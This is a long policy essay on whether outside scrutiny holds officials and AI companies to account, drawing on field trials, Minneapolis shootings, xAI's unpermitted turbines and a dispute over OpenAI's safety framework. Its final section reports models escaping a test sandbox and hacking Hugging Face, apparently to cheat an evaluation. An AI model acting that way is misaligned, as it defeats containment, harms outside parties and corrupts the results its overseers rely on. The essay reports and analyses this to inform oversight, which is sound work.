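Voters can remove a politician, a sanction that patients lack. *Voter information campaigns and political accountability* (Dunning, Grossman and colleagues, 2019) reports seven coordinated trials in six countries that tested whether information about politicians' performance helps voters use this sanction. Independent teams ran the trials, but they agreed on how to pool the results before anyone had seen the data. This made it harder for disappointing results to go unreported, a common problem in this kind of research. Overall, the teams found no evidence that typical nonpartisan information campaigns changed how people voted.

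Politicians may respond to such campaigns despite the pooled result. Raffler and colleagues describe another Ugandan trial, by the political scientists Guy Grossman and Kristin Michelitch, in which politicians worked harder when voters received information about their performance. This happened only in competitive constituencies, and the politicians seem to have been anticipating how voters might react. Olken similarly found that audits had the largest effect on village heads who would soon face an election.

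### Lotteries for government audits in Brazil

Brazil's government chooses municipalities by lottery and audits how they have spent federal money. Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2018), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, used the lottery to measure how an audit affects later behaviour. The sample included 2,241 audits in 1,949 municipalities, according to *Do audits help fight corruption in Brazil?*, a summary from IDP, a Brazilian university. An audit reduced later corruption by 8% and made subsequent legal action 20% more likely.

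The 8% reduction in Brazil can't be compared directly with the reduction of nearly a third in Indonesia, because the two figures measure different effects. Olken compared villages that were sure they would be audited with villages that had little reason to expect it. Avis and colleagues compared municipalities that had already been audited with municipalities that hadn't, and the lottery could select either kind in future. If the risk of selection deterred all mayors equally, the 8% would not include that effect.

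In the working paper, Avis and colleagues attributed most of the reduction from audits to politicians' greater fear of consequences other than losing an election, which would include prosecution. This conclusion comes from a mathematical model of politicians' decisions, so it depends on more assumptions than the 8% estimate does.

### Seeing and punishing

In *Combining bottom-up monitoring and top-down accountability*, Buntaine and Daniels point out that citizens experience bad performance directly, while public institutions can more credibly punish it. The table compares the trials on both points.

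| Trial | Could citizens see the abuse? | Could someone punish it? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesian roads, audits (Olken) | Auditors did the looking | Rarely in court, but villagers heard the findings and could vote | Missing spending of 19.2%, against 27.7% |
| Indonesian roads, invitations (Olken) | They could check their own wages but probably not the quantity of materials | A village meeting could demand money back, but seldom did | Less missing pay, no clear overall effect |
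| Ugandan clinics from 2005 (Björkman and Svensson) | Partly, with report cards | Mainly through social pressure | Under-five mortality a third lower |
| Ugandan clinics from 2014 (Raffler and colleagues) | Partly, with report cards | Patients could not, local officials could | Slightly better care, no overall effect on child deaths |
| Chinese factories, private complaints (Buntaine and colleagues) | Yes, from hourly public data | Yes, the regulator | About 25% fewer violations |
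| Chinese factories, public complaints (Buntaine and colleagues) | Yes, from the same data | Yes, the regulator, with the public watching | More than 60% fewer violations |
| Peruvian forests (Slough and colleagues) | Yes, with alerts and paid patrols | The community chose its own response | Less deforestation, by an uncertain amount |
| Voter information (Dunning and colleagues) | Campaigns told them about performance | Yes, voters | No overall effect on voting |
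| Brazilian municipalities (Avis and colleagues) | Auditors did the looking | Yes, courts and voters | 8% less corruption after an audit |

The trials roughly support the argument that watching needs a credible sanction behind it. The Chinese trial gives the clearest support, because every plant's emissions were visible throughout, and violations fell when complaints gave the regulator a reason to act. The voter trials suggest that a sanction achieves less when it exists only in principle. The main exception is Björkman and Svensson's trial, where clinic staff apparently changed a great deal under little more than social pressure, but the larger trial did not reproduce that result.

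### How far the evidence carries to AI companies

The Chinese trial is most relevant to things AI companies do in public view and under a legal limit, such as xAI's use of gas turbines at its data centres. A public complaint about an unpermitted turbine is much like a Weibo post about a factory, although American regulators may worry less about angry posts.

The safety of an unreleased model is much harder to monitor. Outsiders who read a company's safety framework are like the Indonesian villagers, who could attend a meeting and hear the accounts but could not see how much rock was under the gravel, so Olken had to send engineers to dig. The equivalent for AI developers would be evaluators with access to the models and internal records, which is central oversight.

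Staff at a village clinic also meet the people they have let down, sometimes at the next village meeting, while an AI company's managers may never meet most of the people a careless decision would affect. Employees, customers or investors could still put social pressure on those managers, but none of these trials tested that. A large company can also afford lawyers and publicists that a village road committee can't.

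The trials measured abuses that happen often, such as absent nurses, stolen wages and daily breaches of an emissions limit. Researchers can count these before and after a change, and a regulator can respond to one breach in time to prevent the next. A frontier AI developer might go years without a serious loss of control over a model, and then have one that no later fine could repair. A trial that shows fewer ordinary violations therefore does little to help estimate whether public scrutiny would prevent such an event.

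There are also too few frontier AI developers for a similar experiment. Olken could assign hundreds of villages to each group, and Buntaine and colleagues had thousands of plants. With only a handful of companies, nobody could separate the effect of scrutiny from the effects of other differences between them. The small number does make central oversight easier in one respect, because an authority could inspect every developer instead of choosing some by lottery.

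None of these trials tested AI tools in the hands of citizens. The Peruvian programme came closest, using computers to pick out possible deforestation in satellite images and sending people to check. AI might make information cheaper to produce. According to J-PAL, the original Ugandan programme cost about $10,000 per clinic over four years, mainly because of the data for the report cards. But residents in the larger Ugandan trial also received report cards and put no more pressure on their clinics, so cheaper information would probably not be enough where citizens have no one to take it to.

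## Does filming officials hold them to account?

Phone cameras make it easy to detect what officials do in the street, and in January 2026 many people in Minneapolis were using them to film immigration agents. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had sent the agents there in a campaign called Operation Metro Surge. Augustine (2026) reported in *ICE observers used whistles and Signal chats* that volunteers known as constitutional observers organised to watch the agents. Within 17 days agents shot three people, two of whom died. Cameras recorded all three encounters, and each time the footage seemed to contradict at least part of the federal account.

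### The three shootings

On 7 January an agent of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) shot Renee Good, a 37-year-old mother of three, in her car as she was leaving a protest. The Department of Homeland Security said that she had tried to run officers over and that the agent had fired in self-defence. News organisations that analysed bystander videos found that the car seemed to be turning away from the agent when he fired. The administration insisted that the car had touched him, but this remained in dispute. Some viewers used AI to invent the part of the agent's face hidden by his mask, and accused the wrong people.

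The second shooting, on 14 January, followed a car chase of nearly 20 minutes. Alfredo Aljorna, a Venezuelan immigrant, drove into a snowbank near his home and ran, with an agent chasing him. His cousin Julio Sosa-Celis was waiting outside, and the agent shot Sosa-Celis in the leg. DHS said the next day that three men had beaten the agent with a snow shovel or broom handle before he fired "a defensive shot to defend his life". Mascarenhas and Alvarado report in *ICE's story of a Minneapolis shooting fell apart* that a day later the Justice Department described two attackers and named a different driver.

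A city camera had recorded the struggle, which lasted about 12 seconds. The agent had said it lasted about three minutes. Sosa-Celis dropped his shovel before the struggle began, and it lay in the snow throughout. But the recording has no sound, a tree blocks part of the view, and a shape in the doorway might be a broom, according to Axios' *New video contradicts ICE's original story about North Minneapolis shooting*. Sosa-Celis's lawyer said his client threw a broom toward the agent but never hit him with anything.

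Alex Pretti, an intensive care nurse, was filming agents with his phone on the morning of 24 January. CBS News' *Visual investigation, witness accounts of deadly Minneapolis shooting* (2026) reconstructed what happened from several bystander videos. An officer pushed a woman to the ground and sprayed Pretti with a chemical irritant, and Pretti moved to help her. Several officers then dragged him down. One of them pulled a gun from Pretti's waistband and turned away with it. About a second later, another officer fired the first of roughly ten shots.

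Less than two and a half hours after the shooting, DHS posted that Pretti had "approached" officers with a handgun, had "violently resisted" when they tried to disarm him, and seemed to have wanted to "massacre law enforcement". Kristi Noem, then Secretary of Homeland Security, said he was "brandishing" the weapon, and the White House adviser Stephen Miller called him an assassin. Mustian and Biesecker (2026) reported in *Videos of deadly Minneapolis shooting of Alex Pretti contradict Trump administration statements* that none of the half-dozen bystander videos showed the gun in his hand.

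The videos don't disprove all of the federal account. Pretti had a gun, which he had a permit to carry. He appeared to resist while officers held him down, and officers shouted that he was armed before anyone fired. The officer who fired may not have known that a colleague had already taken the gun. FactCheck.org's *Video Analyses at Odds with DHS Statements on Minneapolis Shooting* cautioned that the public clips might have missed earlier events, and that DHS had body-camera video it had not released.

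### Correcting the record

In Pretti's case, the videos affected the official account almost immediately. By the next day Gregory Bovino, the Border Patrol commander in charge of the operation, was calling the death a "tragedy that was preventable", although he still defended Noem's statement and said an investigation would establish the facts. President Trump, who had called Pretti a gunman, told a reporter that the administration was "reviewing everything". Three days after the shooting, CBS News obtained a preliminary report to Congress by the border agency's internal investigators, which did not mention Pretti reaching for his gun.

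The correction came much more slowly for Sosa-Celis and Aljorna. According to the New York Times, which Axios cites, authorities had the city's video within hours. Minneapolis police gave it to state investigators, who passed it to their federal counterparts, but prosecutors charged the two men without watching it. About a month later the Justice Department dropped the charges, citing "newly discovered evidence". By then both men had spent weeks in jail, and the government had sent their girlfriends to an immigration detention camp in Texas. ICE put two of its agents on leave and acknowledged that they had made "untruthful statements" under oath.

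Publicity probably explains the difference. Anyone with a phone could watch Pretti's death on the day it happened, so officials had to answer questions about it on television the next morning. The city published the Sosa-Celis video only after prosecutors had dropped the case. The Chinese factory trial found a similar gap between the effects of public and private complaints, and there too the regulator already had the data.

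### Punishing the act

Only the non-fatal shooting is known to have led to criminal charges. In May, the Hennepin County Attorney's Office (2026), which prosecutes serious crimes in Minneapolis, charged the ICE agent Christian Castro with four counts of assault and one of falsely reporting a crime. Prosecutors say he shot Sosa-Celis through the front door of a home. Castro was the second federal agent to face charges over the operation. In April, the county accused the first of pointing his gun at two people in a car on a highway.

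Federal prosecutors considered charging Castro with violating Sosa-Celis's civil rights by shooting him but decided against it, according to MPR News' *Feds decline to charge ICE agent in Minneapolis shooting* (2026). A federal grand jury instead indicted him on six counts of making false statements to investigators. Sahan Journal, a Minnesota news site, reported that the city's camera had exposed the alleged lies. The Pulse of NH's *ICE agent faces federal charges for allegedly lying about Minneapolis shooting* described the indictment as the Trump administration's first federal case against an ICE officer involved in its immigration surge.

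PBS's *ICE officer pleads not guilty to lying about shooting* reported that Castro pleaded not guilty in September and that a judge released him with an ankle monitor. A week before the indictment became public, Texas authorities had freed him from jail during a dispute over sending him to Minnesota to face the state charges. Minnesota prosecutors said they were ready to arrest him when he appeared in federal court, according to Law360's *After ICE Agent Federally Indicted, Minn. Officials Plan Arrest*.

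Video is particularly good evidence of a lie, because a prosecutor can compare the statement with the recording. It is weaker evidence that a shooting was a crime, because the legal test in the United States is whether the force was reasonable from the viewpoint of an officer on the scene, and a camera across the street can't record what that officer saw or believed. Use-of-force experts told Mustian and Biesecker that the Pretti clips alone would neither clear the officers nor support a prosecution.

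State investigators therefore needed evidence beyond the clips, and federal officials withheld it. After Good's death, federal officials removed Minnesota's Bureau of Criminal Apprehension from their joint investigation, according to Star Tribune's *Does Mary Moriarty have a path to prosecute ICE agent?*. After Pretti's death, federal officers kept the bureau's team away from the scene even though the bureau had obtained a warrant to search it. The state and the county sued the Justice Department. They did not announce until 13 July that they had Good's car and hard drives containing witness statements and hours of body-camera video, as ABC News' *Minnesota prosecutors obtain long withheld evidence in protest shooting deaths* (2026) reported.

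The evidence has not yet led to a decision on whether to charge the agents in either death. That decision became an issue in the election for county prosecutor (Sledge, 2026, *Decision on Charging Renee Good and Alex Pretti's Killers Looms*). State charges would also face a legal obstacle, because a federal officer can ask to move the case to federal court and claim immunity for acts that were necessary and proper to his duties. In January, the Justice Department drew criticism for not opening a civil rights inquiry into Pretti's death. By September, its investigators were interviewing witnesses for one (KPRC AM 950, 2026, *Federal Investigators Interviewing Witnesses In Alex Pretti Shooting*).

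In August, Pretti's father told reporters, "The videos are pretty clear. But we want justice," according to MPR News' *The fatal shooting of Alex Pretti*. On 1 October, *Minneapolis ICE shootings* (Blume, 2026) described the investigations of all three shootings as far from over. Later that month, according to *Alex Pretti's family say they have no answers* (Edwards and Wild, 2026), Pretti's parents accused the Justice Department of violating their rights under a federal law on crime victims.

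Judges have also questioned the conduct of agents in the operation. In November a federal magistrate judge dismissed charges against a man agents had detained in St. Cloud, a city northwest of Minneapolis. The judge said the agents should be investigated for possible misconduct, including perjury, according to O'Neal (2026), in *Federal judge urges misconduct probe into immigration agents*.

Castro's case went furthest and depended least on citizens with phones. A city camera recorded the video, city police recovered it, and a county prosecutor brought the first charges. The case progressed largely because one level of government was willing to investigate another. Bystanders provided much more footage of Pretti's death, but the federal government controlled the scene, the weapon and the officers' own recordings.

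### Preventing the next one

Agents killed Pretti 17 days after bystanders filmed the killing of Good. The first video had drawn national attention, and observers were filming on the morning Pretti died, but neither prevented his death. This is some evidence against expecting exposure alone to stop officials, within weeks, from using deadly force.

Filming may still have an effect. Nobody knows how many people agents would have shot if no one had been watching. An arrest in which an agent notices a phone and holds back seldom becomes news, so the famous videos mostly show cases where any deterrent failed. Officers in a struggle may also fire without thinking about cameras, while an officer deciding whether to threaten a driver, or what to write in a report, has more time to consider them.

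The deterrence formula also predicts little change over those 17 days. An agent who followed the news after Good's death would have seen senior officials defend the shooting and shut out state investigators, so he would have had little reason to think that punishment had become more likely. Castro's indictment might do more to deter false reports if the case ends in a conviction.

### Studies of cameras and police conduct

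Trials of police body cameras can compare filmed and unfilmed officers, which the Minneapolis cases cannot. The largest is reported in *A Randomized Control Trial Evaluating the Effects of Police Body-Worn Cameras* (Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock, 2019). The researchers worked with the police department in Washington, DC, and used a lottery to choose which of 2,224 officers would wear cameras. Over at least seven months, officers with and without cameras differed only very slightly in their use of force and in complaints from the public, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

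The result surprised many people because an early trial in the small city of Rialto, California, had suggested that cameras cut the use of force by about half. The Washington trial was much larger, but it may have missed some of the effect. Officers without cameras could attend the same incidents as colleagues who had them, and might have behaved better because those cameras were there. Bystanders were presumably filming both groups too, so the trial measured the effect of adding one more camera in a city that already had many.

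Reviews of the wider research disagree. Lum, Koper and colleagues (2020) covered 30 studies in *Body-Worn Cameras' Effects on Police Officers and Citizen Behavior* and found no consistent effect on the use of force. Complaints tended to fall, but the researchers could not tell whether officers were treating people better or people were just complaining less. They also suggested that cameras may reduce force when officers have less freedom to switch them off. In *Body-Worn Cameras in Policing*, Williams and colleagues (2021) estimated that cameras reduce the use of force by nearly 10% and complaints by 17%, which are far smaller reductions than those found in Rialto.

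Police departments store their own body-camera footage and often decide when to release it, whereas a bystander can publish a phone video before the official statement comes out. If publicity is what officers fear, a bystander's phone might have a larger effect than a body camera.

There is less evidence on phones, and no comparable randomised trial seems to exist. Brown (2016), in *The Blue Line on Thin Ice*, surveyed and interviewed front-line officers in Canada, many of whom said they had used force less often or less severely because they might be filmed. Sandhu and Haggerty (2017), in *Policing on Camera*, also studied Canadian officers and found more varied reactions. Some were anxious about cameras, some had grown used to them, and others tried to use them to their advantage. Officers may overstate their own restraint, so these studies are better evidence that officers think about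 cameras than that cameras reduce violence.

### The right to record

The First Amendment to the US Constitution, which guarantees free speech and a free press, generally protects people who openly film officials at work in public. In the leading case, *Glik v. Cunniffe* (2011), Boston police had arrested Simon Glik for filming them as they arrested another man in a park. A federal appeals court held that he had a right to film, and most other federal appeals courts have since reached similar conclusions. The Supreme Court has not ruled directly on the question. The appeals court that covers Minnesota recognised a right to watch the police from a distance in *Chestnut v. Wallace* (2020), but the right to record them is less settled there.

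The right to film has limits. People filming may not trespass or obstruct an arrest, and officers can order them to move back for safety. Some states restrict secret audio recording. Legislators have also tried to set minimum distances. In 2022, Arizona made it a crime to keep filming within eight feet of police activity after a warning, but a federal court struck the law down.

A person whose rights an officer violates may have no remedy. Under a doctrine called qualified immunity, someone who sues an officer for damages must usually show that earlier cases had clearly established the right. In *Frasier v. Evans* (2021), a federal appeals court granted immunity to Denver officers accused of retaliating against a man who had filmed them using force, even though their department had taught them that people may film the police. Federal agents are even harder to sue. In *Egbert v. Boule* (2022),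 a case about a Border Patrol agent, the Supreme Court ruled that people cannot claim damages directly under the Constitution from federal officers who retaliate against them for protected speech.

The physical risk can be far worse. Officers pushed and sprayed people who were observing them on the morning Pretti died, and he had been filming minutes before they shot him. That doesn't prove they shot him for filming, since he was also armed and had stepped in to help someone. The phone he was holding may contain important evidence, but two days after his death federal officials had neither released its footage nor shared it with state investigators. Observers who came through the winter unhurt may still face legal trouble. Augustine reported in November that some were facing threats of prosecution, which make the volunteer's dilemma worse.

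## What can outsiders discover about AI companies, and what follows when they do?

Bystanders in Minneapolis could film federal agents because the agents were working in the street. AI companies work mostly indoors, but training and running large models takes so much electricity that some of the evidence is visible from outside. A big data centre needs land, a power supply and cooling equipment. Its owner usually has to apply for permits, which are public, and often publishes documents about the models and their safety.

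### Measuring a data centre from above

Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, launched a public database of the largest AI data centres in November 2025. Its researchers estimate the size of a site in roughly four steps:

1. They find the site through company announcements, news reports and permit applications, and collect satellite images of it from different dates.
2. They count and measure the cooling equipment. Almost all the electricity that enters a computer chip leaves it as heat, and the machines that remove the heat usually sit on the roof or beside the building.
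3. They use the cooling capacity to estimate how much power the computers can draw, and check this against permits, electrical equipment and the company's own statements.
4. They convert power into computing capacity, based on the chips that the company has probably installed.

Outsiders can use these estimates to check companies' claims. In January 2026, Elon Musk announced that xAI's Colossus 2 was operating as the world's first gigawatt training cluster. Epoch AI estimated that the site had only about 350 megawatts of cooling capacity, roughly a third of a gigawatt. Epoch's own earlier forecast, that Colossus 2 would reach a gigawatt early in 2026, had also been too optimistic. It is easier to count the machines already in place than to predict when a company will finish installing the rest.

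Even counting cooling units leaves a lot of room for error. A photograph doesn't show how fast a fan spins, so two units of the same size may remove quite different amounts of heat. If researchers overestimate the capacity of one unit by 30%, they will also overestimate the total cooling capacity of a site full of identical units by 30%, even if they count the units correctly. A company may also install spare cooling or leave part of a building empty.

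Power equipment provides a second estimate. Twenty-seven gas turbines at Colossus 2 could together generate at least 495 megawatts, or about 18 megawatts each, according to a lawsuit over them. That would be enough for almost 250,000 chips if each needed 2 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, or 330,000 if each needed 1.5 kilowatts. But when journalists flew a thermal camera over the site in January, only 15 turbines were running. If all the turbines were the same size, those 15 could produce about 275 megawatts, which is much closer to Epoch AI's figure for cooling than to Musk's gigawatt.

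None of these methods shows who is using the computers. xAI told a court in October that its facilities in Southaven, Mississippi, also support Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini (Bot Mutiny, *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting*, 2026). An outsider who assumed that all of the site's computing power went to xAI's own chatbot, Grok, would have overestimated how much was available for it.

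### From Memphis to Southaven

xAI opened its first large data centre, Colossus 1, in South Memphis, Tennessee, in June 2024, and powered it with gas turbines that had no air permits. In April 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC), a nonprofit legal group, released thermal images of the site. Unlike ordinary aerial photographs, thermal images show which turbines are hot and therefore running. The images revealed more than 30 unpermitted turbines, according to *'A different set of rules'*, an investigation by the nonprofit newsroom Floodlight.

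County officials said the turbines needed no permit, although the EPA had long held that such turbines require one. After months of local opposition, the county health department granted a permit for 15 turbines on 2 July 2025. A satellite image from the day before showed at least 24 still on the site, and xAI had installed 35 in all, according to the Southern Environmental Law Center's *Memphis health leaders grant air permit for xAI data center* (2025).

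Exposure may have helped bring some of the turbines under a permit, but the county didn't punish xAI for having run them without one. The company then did much the same thing just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, where it parked turbines on trailers to power Colossus 2. Mississippi's environmental regulator told xAI in July 2025 that these turbines wouldn't need permits because they were mobile and would each stay for less than 12 months.

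On 15 January 2026 the EPA published a rule restating its view that such turbines need permits. The agency warned that an exemption "could leave these engines subject to no emission standards at all". Nearly two weeks later, Floodlight's drone found 27 turbines in Southaven, 15 of them running. Its reporters asked several experts to analyse the images, and obtained public records showing that 18 of the 27 had been in use since at least November. Bruce Buckheit, a former head of air enforcement at the EPA, looked at the images and the regulations and called the operation "a violation of the law".

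By this point outsiders had detected the turbines and verified that they were running, but no authority wanted to act. The state regulator replied that the new federal rule did not change its decision. The EPA declined to answer questions about the turbines and referred reporters to local authorities on permits. In March the state issued a permit for 41 permanent turbines at the site, with a capacity of 1.2 gigawatts. Wittenberg (2026) reported in *xAI gets air permit for unauthorized gas turbines* that about 20 turbines were already running without a permit.

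The NAACP, a civil rights organisation with members near the plant, sued xAI and its subsidiary MZX Tech in April. The number of turbines then roughly doubled. Gizmodo, citing WIRED, reported 57 by mid-May. *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (Lin, 2026) reports that the suit concerned 69 turbines by October.

| Date | Site | Turbines | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
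| April 2025 | Memphis | More than 30 | Thermal images from SELC |
| 1 July 2025 | Memphis | At least 24 | Satellite image |
| 2 July 2025 | Memphis | 15 permitted | County permit |
| Summer 2025 | Southaven | 18 | Press report, in Bot Mutiny |
| Late January 2026 | Southaven | 27, of which 15 running | Drone images from Floodlight |
| April 2026 | Southaven | At least 27 | The NAACP's complaint |
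| Mid-May 2026 | Southaven | 57 | WIRED, in Gizmodo |
| October 2026 | Southaven | 69 | Press report by Lin |

The last figure may include turbines that are no longer there. xAI told the court in October that it had shut down and removed "nearly a dozen", and that an enforceable state order set a retirement date for each of the others. The lawsuit may have prompted this, but xAI had applied for its permanent turbines in January, before anyone threatened to sue over Southaven. The regulator has allowed some of the temporary turbines to stay an extra five months because the permanent ones are late.

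### The lawsuit

Anyone bringing a citizen suit under the Clean Air Act must normally give the polluter, the state and the EPA 60 days' notice. This gives the polluter time to comply and either government time to bring its own case. If either government is already diligently pursuing the violation in court, the citizen usually cannot start a separate suit. The NAACP sent its notice on 13 February 2026 and sued on 14 April, after neither government had acted.

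Its lawyers, from SELC and the environmental law group Earthjustice, argue that the turbines together form a power plant and that a major source of pollution needs a permit before construction. According to Earthjustice's *NAACP Sues xAI for Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plant*, the plant could emit more than 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, which would probably make it the largest industrial source of these smog-forming gases in the Memphis area. The lawyers want the court to stop the unpermitted turbines, order better pollution controls and impose a penalty for each day of violation. In May they also asked for a preliminary injunction, which would stop the turbines while the case continues.

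Much of the dispute is about whether a turbine on a trailer is "mobile". The plaintiffs pointed out that each one weighs 200,000 pounds and is more than 100 feet long, as Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Asks Judge to Order Elon Musk's xAI to Shut Down* (2026) reported. They also argued that Mississippi has no power to exempt a pollution source from a federal requirement. xAI replied that it had relied on the state's written approval.

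The company also disputes that the turbines have done harm. It says Southaven and Memphis officially meet federal standards for ozone, nitrogen dioxide and fine particles, and that monitoring and modelling show the turbines will not change that. SELC and Earthjustice say the area fails to meet the national smog standard. Both could be right if the area's official status lags behind recent measurements.

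xAI's other arguments would have ended the case without deciding whether it had polluted illegally. It argued that the NAACP could not sue on behalf of its members, and that the Clean Air Act gives states the main responsibility for air quality. It also called citizen suits unconstitutional on the ground that only the executive branch may enforce federal law. Companies had used that last argument in two other cases that the Supreme Court declined to hear in 2025, according to Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk's xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026).

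In June the Justice Department asked to join the case and have it dismissed. According to Mississippi Free Press, the department wrote that the NAACP "threatens American national, economic, and energy security" by trying to cut off power to AI that the military uses. xAI later told an appeals court that the armed forces relied on Grok for choosing targets in a current conflict, and that an injunction would make Grok "effectively cease to function" and cost billions of dollars.

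Judge Debra Brown ruled against the government on 19 October. She allowed the EPA to take part in the suit but found that the Clean Air Act gives the government no power to end it. According to Lin, she wrote that Congress wanted people to be able to bring such cases when the authorities chose not to enforce the Act, whatever their reasons. The government had already appealed, treating the long wait for a decision as a refusal. She ruled the appeal premature, and the appeals court declined to pause the case, according to The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026).

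On 30 October she refused xAI's own request to dismiss the case. *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026) reports that she accepted that the state had told xAI the turbines were exempt, but held that this did not bind the court. She found that the plant is not a mobile source under the federal rules that Mississippi's plan adopts. She also rejected the constitutional argument, because people who bring citizen suits act for themselves and so do not exercise the government's executive power.

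The judge has not decided whether xAI broke the law, although the company has lost what seemed to be its main defence. She had also not ruled on the injunction as of the latest update in Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn't Harm Our Communities*, which covers the decision of 30 October. The Justice Department is still trying to stop the suit. A week before that decision, it filed its own complaint asking the court to declare that the suit cannot go ahead over the government's objection, as Bot Mutiny's *U.S. Moves to Block NAACP Suit Over xAI Grok Turbines* (2026) reported.

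Even if the NAACP wins, the penalty may be small compared with what xAI gained. The maximum is $124,426 a day for each violation. Over a year of operation, that maximum comes to about $45 million if the court treats the whole plant as one violation, or about $1.2 billion if it counts each of the original 27 turbines separately. xAI itself says losing the power would cost it billions. By Becker's deterrence formula, a penalty near $45 million would probably not have deterred xAI even if it had been certain to pay.

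An injunction would matter more, because it would take away the gain, but it has to arrive in time. xAI needed the temporary turbines only until the permanent ones were ready, and it had been running turbines in Southaven for more than a year when the judge made her October rulings. Even a slow victory could affect other companies. Many are building gas plants for their data centres, and they now know that a federal court has rejected the argument that putting turbines on trailers makes them exempt.

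### A safety framework and a coding model

Outsiders can also compare what an AI company does with what it promised to do. In February 2026, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, California's AI safety law, when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. The group's main evidence was two documents OpenAI had published, its safety framework and the report it released with the model.

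SB 53 makes this kind of comparison easier. A large developer must publish a framework describing how it will manage catastrophic risks, which the law defines as incidents that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. It must follow the framework, review it at least once a year and explain any important change within 30 days. When it releases a new frontier model, it must publish a report summarising its risk assessments and how much outside evaluators were involved. It may black out trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but must describe what kind of information it removed and why.

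The law also forbids large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they are following their frameworks, unless they made the statements in good faith and the statements were reasonable at the time. Each company largely chooses its own framework. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, described the law's demands as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

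GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity, a rating for models that might remove existing obstacles to large-scale hacking. OpenAI wasn't sure the model was that capable but couldn't rule it out. It described extensive protections against customers who might misuse the model. The Midas Project's complaint was about protections against the model itself, in case it deceived its developers, sabotaged their research or hid its abilities. The group argued that OpenAI's framework required these protections for any model rated High in cybersecurity, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

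OpenAI had already addressed the point in a note in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the report it published with the model. The company acknowledged that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and could suggest that a High cybersecurity rating was enough to require such safeguards wherever it used a model internally. OpenAI said it had meant to require them only when that rating occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, and promised to clarify the wording in future versions. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, answered that the original wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me".

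If OpenAI's reading is right, the case depends on whether the model had long-range autonomy. The company told Fortune that the model had not shown it in "proxy evaluations" and that internal experts agreed. But OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that it had no robust test for this ability, and some of the card's other findings suggest the model may have had it. In simulated cyberattacks, the model's performance suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". A US government testing centre also saw it make progress on difficult tasks after tens of hours of work. Neither result proves that the model reached whatever level OpenAI had in mind, but both make it harder to assume that it didn't. The Midas Project made a similar argument, noting that an earlier, less advanced model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

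OpenAI would have more trouble under the watchdog's reading. It had been monitoring its staff's use of Codex models for five months, but only after the fact, so the monitoring could not stop harm as it happened. OpenAI wrote that this monitoring would not be adequate for a formal report on safeguards against internal risks. It argued that such a report wasn't required, and told Fortune it was "confident" that it had complied with SB 53.

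Only California's Attorney General can take the dispute to court, by seeking penalties under SB 53. In February, his office said it was committed to enforcing state law but could not confirm or deny an investigation. No enforcement action over GPT-5.3-Codex seems to have become public since then. The office may be investigating confidentially, or it may have accepted OpenAI's explanation, but the Midas Project cannot tell which.

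OpenAI had already promised to revise its framework before the Midas Project accused it. The revision could improve the framework, but it also shows a weakness in holding a company to its own rules. If watchdogs find that a company's conduct doesn't match its rules, the company can change the rules instead of its conduct. SB 53 requires the company to publish a justification for the change, which at least gives watchdogs something to criticise.

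### Who can go to court

The NAACP and the Midas Project both based their accusations on evidence that anyone could examine, and in both cases regulators took no visible action against the company. The NAACP could then sue. The state regulator's refusal to act, the EPA's silence and the Justice Department's opposition have slowed its case but not stopped it. The Midas Project's case could go no further under SB 53 unless the Attorney General acted.

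A right to sue can also reveal new facts. xAI's statements about military targeting, its other AI customers and its schedule for retiring the turbines came from filings in the lawsuit. A judge can order a company to produce documents it would not give a journalist. By contrast, OpenAI answered the Midas Project through a spokesperson, who could choose what to reveal.

Citizen suits are still expensive, and the plaintiffs don't keep the penalties, which mostly go to the US Treasury. This is a version of the volunteer's dilemma, since all the neighbours would benefit from cleaner air whoever paid the lawyers. The Clean Air Act reduces the problem by letting courts order one side to pay the other's legal costs. In this case, two established legal charities were also willing to do the work.

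Legislators couldn't simply copy the Clean Air Act's citizen-suit provision into SB 53. Federal courts normally require plaintiffs to show that they in particular were injured. People who live half a mile from a turbine can show how it affects them, but few people could show that a missing safeguard on a coding model had injured them. California's courts are more flexible, but that could allow rival companies to sue each other over doubtful readings of long documents. Companies also write their own frameworks, so they might respond to the threat of lawsuits by making fewer or vaguer promises, whereas a regulator sets the limits in a polluter's air permit.

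### What leaves no trace outside

Outsiders can detect turbines by the heat they give off, and they can learn about a new frontier model from the report that SB 53 requires when a company releases it. They have much less evidence about a model before its release. Satellite images, for example, couldn't show whether a model in a data centre was trying to break out of a test or helping with homework.

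In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment that was supposed to be isolated, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that the models were apparently looking for information that would help them cheat on an internal evaluation.

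In an August letter to OpenAI, several state attorneys general wrote that the company had "failed to confirm" that the environment was secure (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). They cited Reuters, whose sources said OpenAI did not notice the attack for a week. If the company's own staff missed it, a watchdog reading published documents had no chance of catching it. The victim was better placed to notice, but only because the models attacked someone outside the company. If they had sabotaged OpenAI's own research, no outsider would have had a reason to look.

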